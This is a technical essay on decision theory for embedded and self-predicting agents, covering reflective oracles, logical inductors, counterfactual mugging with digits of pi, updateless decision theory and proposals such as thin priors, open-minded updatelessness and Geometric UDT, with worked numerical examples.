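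In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend self-prediction to agents with hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, so an agent's own actions can be evidence about everything else. The paper illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. An agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. In classical game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's.

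They also give the agents a Solomonoff prior over universes, and prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. A universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, because the agents can share code. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, adding an identical one might take 20 more, while adding an unrelated agent of the same complexity would take another 1,000.

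Meulemans and colleagues first assume that the agents' priors contain a grain of truth. They prove that such agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about the universe and its similarity to others. They then use reflective oracles to construct priors that satisfy the assumption. This shows that mutual prediction can be consistent, but an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently could still be wrong. The convergence result doesn't extend to the stronger "embedded equilibrium", which requires policies to be best given the agents' true similarities.

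This approach makes the credence of an agent that defers to a program one more fact about the universe to predict. A driver who notices that they are becoming confident the bridge will be clear can take this as evidence that other drivers are too, and therefore that the bridge will be jammed. The approach doesn't remove the jump in the threshold program and still relies on the oracle's random answers to handle it.

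### Sentences about today's prices

A logical inductor needs neither an oracle nor an uncomputable distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its beliefs about its own prices become accurate over time. For example, given a sequence of sentences such as "today's price for φ is between 60 and 70 cents", one for each day, the inductor eventually prices the true ones near $1 and the false ones near $0, except on days when φ's price is very close to 60 or 70 cents. The width of these exceptional zones shrinks to zero over time. The probabilistic reflection principle has a similar gap at the endpoints because it uses open intervals, but the inductor's beliefs about its prices are only approximately accurate, and only eventually.

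For each day n, consider a sentence stating that its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents as n grows. If the price kept falling well below 80 cents, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could buy them and collect a dollar for each. If it kept rising well above 80 cents, a trader could sell shares that turned out to be worthless. The paper compares the inductor to someone whose friend will use a brain scanner at 10 a.m. tomorrow to check whether they are less than 80 percent confident of this very claim. The claim looks false to them as they become more confident in it and true as they become less confident.

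The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient method can reliably predict which side it will fall on. The proportion of these sentences that have been true so far keeps returning to about 80 percent, so the price fairly summarizes the record even though it determines whether each sentence is true.

The threshold program can be treated the same way. Suppose it reads the inductor's price on day n for a sentence An, and replace the coin with remote digits of pi that no efficient method can predict, so that An is a mathematical claim. If the price were 45 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader who bought on those days would pay at most 45 cents for shares worth 90 cents on average. If it were 55 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares worth 10 cents on average for at least 55. The price must therefore approach 50 cents, but each day the program still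 prints 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which side of the threshold the price is on.

A bookmaker who could see the exact price before trading would still gain about 40 cents per share every day. The inductor avoids this loss only because its traders' orders must change continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. This restriction is reasonable for most sentences, where a billionth of a cent makes no difference, but for the threshold program it rules out the one strategy that would reliably win.

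### What a computable agent can do

Of these remedies, only the logical inductor is a program that an agent could run as it stands, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. An agent that used it would have no guarantee about today's price and no protection from someone who reads that price exactly.

An agent that faces only a few programs can also compute the part of a reflective oracle that it needs. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a finite list of questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. The programs on the list may ask only questions that are also on the list, and there must be a limit on how many each can ask. With n questions and at most B calls to the oracle per program, the game has n × (2B + 1) players. For the threshold program, which asks one question once, it has three:

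- The main player chooses yes or no, and its probability of choosing yes becomes the oracle's. "No" always pays 0.5. "Yes" pays 0.1 if the copying player chooses yes, and 0.9 if the copying player chooses no.
- The copying player stands in for the answer that the program receives.
- The third player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copying player. In equilibrium, this forces the copying player to choose yes exactly as often as the main player does.

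If the main player always chose "yes", the payoff for "yes" would be 0.1 and the player would prefer "no". If it always chose "no", the payoff for "yes" would be 0.9. In equilibrium it chooses each half the time, because the payoff for "yes" is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, the same as for "no". A program can approximate such equilibria to any desired accuracy, but even 100 questions with up to ten calls each would need a game with 2,100 players. The agent is also less general, because the list has to include every program that matters. The programs, in turn, have to accept the oracle's random answers.

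A program that reads the agent's stored credence digit by digit doesn't accept random answers, but the agent could toss a coin to decide whether to store 0.499 or 0.501. Before the toss, heads has a chance of 0.5, and either stored number is within 0.001 of that. But if the agent looks at the stored number, it can work out what the program prints, and it should no longer bet at even odds. The agent therefore can't both know its own credence exactly and rely on it.

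An agent that does know its credence can still avoid expected losses by quoting two prices. The chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9, whatever number the program reads. If the agent pays at most 10 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and sells one for at least 90 cents, it never expects to lose money on either trade. It then bets using a range instead of a single credence, and it must turn down every bet at a price between 10 and 90 cents.

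## Whether to fix the prior before or after learning logical facts

An agent that defers to a program has to decide how much to compute before it acts. With an ordinary bet, a coherent agent never expects to lose by doing a free calculation first, and in the pi-digit coin example, knowing the digit before betting was worth 60 cents. But in some decisions, the agent's payoff depends on what it would have done if the calculation had come out differently. Before calculating, the agent may then prefer to keep acting on its current probabilities even after it learns the result.

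### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Vladimir Nesov proposed the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in 2009. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a being called Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows these rules.

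Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with a remote digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid for an even one. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in each case can work out what a policy of paying is worth:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45

A policy of refusing earns nothing, so the agent prefers a policy of paying. Omega then announces that the digit is even, and the agent confirms this by computing the digit. Paying would now certainly lose the agent $10. The agent has only finished a calculation, and its goals and Omega's rules are unchanged.

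An updateful agent refuses to pay because it decides by its current beliefs, while an updateless agent pays because it follows a policy it chose using a fixed prior. Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009. Many people who accept the theory's advice about the coin hesitate over the digit, where the agent gives up $10 for the sake of a case it can prove impossible, rather than one that could have happened.

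The second problem may not make sense, because Omega has to work out what the agent would do if a false mathematical claim were true. Nesov imagines that Omega finds the expression in the agent's code that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces it with the opposite answer, and runs the altered code. A commenter objected that no objective fact determines what an agent would do if 1 were even, so the result depends on Omega's own code. It is clearer what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, since Omega can run the agent's code on that input. But an agent that computes the digit itself would notice the lie. *Doubts about Updatelessness* adds that universal inductors, a variant of logical inductors that assigns probabilities to strings of bits, are surprisingly hard to fool about a distant digit.

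The same commenter suggested a way to avoid impossible worlds. If Omega makes its predictions by running altered copies of the agent, an agent that calculates "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is a copy whose code Omega has changed. It should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit, and paying becomes an ordinary gamble. This seems the clearest justification for paying, but it applies only if Omega runs such copies.

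### The case for a fixed logical prior

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, cousin_it argues that consistency gives an agent a reason to pay. Suppose an AI must write a successor program that will face the mugging. The AI can't compute the digit but the successor can, and the AI receives whatever the successor earns. Programming the successor to pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. An AI with a credence of 0.5 accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. If the AI itself later became able to compute the digit and then refused to pay, it would be doing what it had programmed its successor not to do.

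It seems to follow that the AI should start with a prior over mathematical claims and keep it forever. cousin_it calls this "a very tall order", since the AI might have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. An AI that already knew that 2 + 2 = 4 when it fixed its prior would never have wanted to pay in a mugging based on that fact, which answers part of the worry. The hard cases involve facts that were once uncertain and have since become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

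Commenters disagreed about whether a digit of pi is enough like a coin toss to be treated the same way. One described a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. To someone who can't solve the problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels just like ordinary ignorance. Another replied that an agent learns from a coin toss where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, but learns from a digit of pi what the worlds in the collection are like. On that view, an agent that computes the digit has learned that it was evaluating its policies wrongly, and it probably shouldn't pay. The distinction is real, but it doesn't refute the argument about successors, because the AI has to write the program before it knows which collection is the right one.

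An agent with a fixed prior can still use what it computes. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from 2013, recommends paying in the mugging but calculating the digit when someone offers a straight bet on it. Both choices can be best under the same prior. At a credence of 0.5, the policy "compute the digit, then bet $1 on the right answer at even odds" is worth $1, and betting without computing is worth nothing. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes the more general point that an updateless agent may let its actions depend on new information whenever doing so is better according to its prior. It may not, however, change the probabilities it uses to judge its policies.

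### Thin priors and small priors

An agent can keep such a prior only if it can compute the prior and the prior doesn't absorb mathematical facts as the agent computes more. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, calls a prior like this a thin prior. He describes the conflict as a change in what the agent cares about. Before it knows the digit, the agent has to trade off gains in the even case against gains in the odd case, but afterwards it ignores one of the cases.

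He sets out what a thin prior would have to do:

- **Stay updateless.** The agent can compute the prior more precisely by thinking longer, but this must not make the prior penalise worlds for violating newly discovered facts.
- **Know the consequences of policies.** Otherwise the agent can't use it to choose between paying and refusing.
- **Learn from computations.** Given the result of any calculation, however long, the prior should yield sensible conditional probabilities.
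- **Be thin, not small.** A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once. The agent uses it to decide which computations to run next, and these decide everything that follows.

A small prior avoids the conflict trivially, since the agent never goes back to it. But then we can say only that the agent does whatever seemed best at one moment long ago. Benson-Tilsen wants a prior that still describes the agent's beliefs much later, so that people can understand what the agent will do. He would accept a small prior if people understood it well and it contained enough for the agent to learn from later computations.

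The pi-digit coin shows what he is asking for. Suppose the agent has computed the 10^100th binary digit and found that it is 1. The table compares a logical inductor that has done this calculation with an ideal thin prior:

| Probability | Inductor after the calculation | Thin prior after the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| the digit is 1 | close to 1 | 0.5 |
| heads | close to 0.9 | 0.55 |
| heads, given that the digit is 1 | close to 0.9 | 0.9 |
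| heads, given that the digit is 0 | no reliable answer | 0.2 |

An agent with the thin prior uses the third row for an ordinary bet on the coin, and it bets as well as the inductor does. It needs the last row only when someone's treatment of it depends on what it would have done if the digit had been 0.

Benson-Tilsen explains why a universal inductor doesn't provide a thin prior even if we always condition it on the same short list of axioms. Given enough axioms of arithmetic to define pi, the inductor's probability that the 10^100th binary digit is 0 is about 0.5 at best on day 10, but close to 0 or 1 on day 10^100. The axioms haven't changed, but by the later day the traders have had time to compute the digit. The agent can't undo this by asking what probability the inductor would have assigned if the computation had come out the other way, because the inductor keeps no record of that.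 *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports a related failure, in which a construction was updateless about which mathematical theory was true but not about the results of computations.

Benson-Tilsen also allows for replacing the single distribution with a system that takes any list of supposed results, including false ones, and returns a best guess about everything else. If its guesses always obeyed the ordinary rule for conditional probability, the system would amount to one prior. Otherwise it would be more general, and people might have to use their judgement to decide what is true "in the world where this digit is 0". He concedes that what makes a thin prior good may then have no purely mathematical answer.

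### Arbitrary early beliefs

The case against a fixed logical prior is that it binds an agent to its earliest mathematical beliefs, which are unreliable. Demski and colleagues conclude that policies chosen using a logical inductor's early prices would be basically arbitrary, because those prices can be almost anything.

If the agent's credence that the digit is even is e, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − e) − 10e, or 100 − 110e, dollars. Suppose that on day 10 the agent's credence is 0.95, for no good reason. Paying is then worth −$4.50, so an agent bound by its day-10 beliefs refuses. By day 1,000 it has learned to assign credence 0.5 to a remote digit being even, and paying is worth $45. The argument about successors applies on both days. On day 10 the agent wants to bind its later self to refuse, and on day 1,000 to pay, so if the day-10 decision stands, it is only because the agent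 made it first.

A bad prior can also cost the agent money in situations it fully understands. Suppose the agent fixes a credence of 0.9 in some claim and later finds a short proof that the claim is false. It will still give up $10 in the actual world if doing so would have earned it more than about $1.11 had the claim been true, because 0.9 × $1.11 ≈ 0.1 × $10.

One compromise is to be updateless about coin tosses and other observations, but to update on every calculation. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it loses only in muggings based on a mathematical fact. If it foresees such a mugging before it knows the fact, it can still write a successor that pays. These muggings may be so rare that the agent loses little overall. But it still has an incentive to self-modify, and removing that incentive was the original reason for wanting a fixed prior.

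### Two versions of the biased coin

Demski and colleagues look for a rule that tells an agent when to act as if it had updated. They change the mugging so that Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some demonstration tosses before the one that counts. If that one lands tails, Omega decides whether to give the agent $100 in one of two ways:

- **Version A:** Omega asks what the agent would have done after heads, given the demonstration tosses it actually saw.
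- **Version B:** Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of giving up the $10, taken across all the demonstrations it might have seen.

In Version A, the agent should use the demonstration. If its updated probability of heads is h, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive only when h is below 10/11. Laplace's rule gives h = 10/11 after nine heads in a row, so the agent should pay after eight heads and refuse after ten.

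In Version B, Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent should pay whatever it saw. Paying after a particular demonstration raises Omega's overall probability of handing over the $100, and that money arrives whenever the final toss is tails, which has a probability of 1/2 before any demonstration. The decision to pay is therefore worth 50 − 10h per occasion on which that demonstration occurs:

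| Demonstration | Probability of heads | Value of paying, Version A | Value of paying, Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tosses | 1/2 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| eight heads | 9/10 | $1.00 | $41.00 |
| nine heads | 10/11 | $0.00 | $40.91 |
| ten heads | 11/12 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |

The tosses still affect the expected cost in Version B, but that cost can't exceed $10. An updateless agent with the right prior handles both versions correctly without any special instruction. It acts on the demonstration exactly when Omega's prediction also depends on the demonstration.

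To generalise this, Demski and colleagues split the expected utility of an action into branches, one for each possible observation o:

E(u | action) = Σ p(o | action) × E(u | action, o)

If an agent's action makes no noticeable difference to the other branches or to the probabilities of the branches, only the agent's own branch matters, and the agent behaves as if it had updated. This is true of a straight bet on a digit, because betting on "even" in the even branch changes nothing in the odd branch. In the mugging, however, paying in the even branch is worth $100 in the odd branch, so the agent has a reason not to update.

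If computations worked like coin tosses, this would answer much of the objection about arbitrary early beliefs. An agent with a bad prior would act on its later, better calculations in nearly every decision, and the old prior would matter only where branches affect one another. But the formula needs a list of possible observations, and it isn't clear what an agent observes when it merely thinks.

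### Bayesian logical induction

Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each set of beliefs the agent might come to hold. This is a problem for a logical inductor, which prices only finitely many sentences on any day. A sentence listing all of those prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced, so the inductor can't estimate how likely it is to end up with a particular list.

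Eisenstat's unpublished answer, which he calls Bayesian logical induction, begins with an inductor whose daily prices obey the elementary rules of probability. Call a sentence small if some trader can trade it that day, and large otherwise. The prices of large sentences can be set in any way without affecting whether traders can exploit the market. Eisenstat uses this freedom as follows:

1. Small sentences keep their prices, rounded so that only finitely many price lists are possible each day.
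2. Conditional on the large sentence "the price list on a later day is L", every sentence has the price that L gives it.
3. If the condition mentions lists for several days, the latest one decides.
4. Today's price for a sentence equals the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probabilities of tomorrow's lists.

The second rule is the deference equation with the agent's own later price list as the expert. The fourth is the averaging formula that follows from it. Suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 90 or 30 cents. The two lists must then have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, because 1/3 × 90 + 2/3 × 30 = 50. If the price moves to 90 cents, we can describe the change as ordinary conditioning on "tomorrow's list is the 90-cent one", even though the price moved because a trader finished a calculation.

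This gives the agent something to count as an observation, but the rules are too weak. They permit an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. The averages then balance perfectly, but the inductor has given probability zero to every price change that actually occurs. Demski and colleagues also note that the inductor's beliefs about small sentences would probably conflict with this certainty. They suggest further requirements. For example, the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a general claim should believe its instances, even the very long ones. Martín Soto proposed the second requirement, which is meant to carry what the agent knows about the consequences of its actions over to the large sentences that describe its policies.

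Demski and colleagues only conjecture that some set of requirements like these will be enough. Soto and Demski had defined a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors in 2023, but *Understanding Trust* concedes that it wasn't very good. Bayesian logical induction also leaves open which day's prices should serve as the fixed prior. If the agent uses an early day's prices, it still weights its possible future beliefs by probabilities it chose before it knew much.

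### Open-minded updatelessness

Another approach lets the agent revise its prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that have never thought of some important possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan when the possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. This differs from conditioning because the old prior assigned no probability to the new possibility.

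Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if neither does. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and swerves if he expects her to keep going, so Alice plans never to swerve. Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she should have given probability c to him being crazy, her plan was worth −10c and swerving was worth −1, so she should swerve when c is above 0.1. An open-minded Alice who settles on c = 0.5 swerves and loses 1 instead of an expected 5.

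However, a sane driver who knows that Alice is open-minded can keep going to make her think of crazy drivers and give way. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always be best by the revised prior and always be safe from this sort of exploitation. They prefer the first property, but leave open whether agents should update on logical evidence.

Demski extended the idea to evidence and calculation in a 2024 essay. He imagines a mugger who returns every week forever, using the same coin toss or the same digit of pi each time. Under the fixed prior, the thousandth payment is as worthwhile as the first, although by then the agent has given up a lot for a case it has known for years to be false. He also worries that a broad prior will include strange worlds that reward people for how they behave in other worlds, and that an updateless agent would keep acting on these imaginary rewards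 whatever it learned about its own world. His overview, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

*Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes dividing the prior into hypotheses, taking the updateful policy as a fallback, and selecting the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. For example, the two hypotheses might be "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd". In the original mugging, the agent refuses to pay because paying gains $100 under one hypothesis but loses $10 under the other. If a second mugging is added with the roles of even and odd reversed, paying in both gains $90 under each hypothesis, so the agent pays. *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws a similar line between cases where being updateless is all upside and mixed cases, and argues that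 only the first kind allows good general guarantees.

Demski's motivating problem is an AI that has to learn what people value. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether rainbows or puppies are valuable, but will find out. It can make 100 units of value from rainbows or 90 from puppies, and the value under each hypothesis includes what the AI would make if the other hypothesis were true. With equal weights, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while following the evidence is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. Under a fixed prior, the AI should therefore make rainbows even after it learns that only puppies matter. Under Demski's rule, it should follow the evidence, because always making rainbows would reduce the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0.

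A critic objected that if equal weights are the best account of what we want, the AI should make rainbows. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski accepts this conditional but replies that the weights could instead express uncertainty about our true values, in which case the best result is to serve whichever values turn out to be true. This is a good reply for values, and it also applies to an agent that isn't sure which prior it ought to have. But the rule's answer depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis leaves the digit uncertain, with probability 0.5, paying is worth $45 under that hypothesis, and the agent pays in the original mugging after all.

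Critics of open-mindedness can also repeat the argument about successors, because an agent that expects to revise its prior may want to prevent the revision in advance. Macé and colleagues accept that an agent will sometimes want to do this, for example if it expects to acquire beliefs that it doesn't now endorse, or if others would treat it better for having a fixed policy.

### What a theorem would have to show

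A satisfactory theorem would first have to establish that a suitable prior exists. The prior would have to be computable, and more computation would have to make it more precise without settling the digits of pi. It should also give sensible conditional probabilities for results that the agent has since refuted. The theorem would also need to specify which methods of prediction Omega may use, since no agent can do well against every way of deciding what it would have done if 1 were even.

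It would then have to show that an agent with this prior pays in the digit mugging, yet acts on its calculations when its choice has no effect on other branches, as in Version A of the biased coin. The existing theorems about self-modification don't show this. They assume that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself, and a bad prior can make it fail. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times and $5 for pressing red both times. An agent that decides one press at a time will choose red if it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other press being red. The definition of a logical inductor allows such a probability on an early day.

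The theorem should also limit the damage from bad early beliefs, but it can't do this without some disagreement between the agent's earlier and later selves. In the weekly mugging, an agent that eventually acts on the facts it has learned must stop paying at some point, although in the first week it would have wanted to keep paying forever. The theorem could show that this disagreement is small. If the agent values each week's money 1 percent less than the previous week's, paying forever is worth $4,500 by its original prior, and stopping after 500 weeks gives up only about $30 of that. The agent therefore has no reason to bind itself to keep paying if doing so would cost more than $30. Nobody has yet proved a theorem with all these properties.
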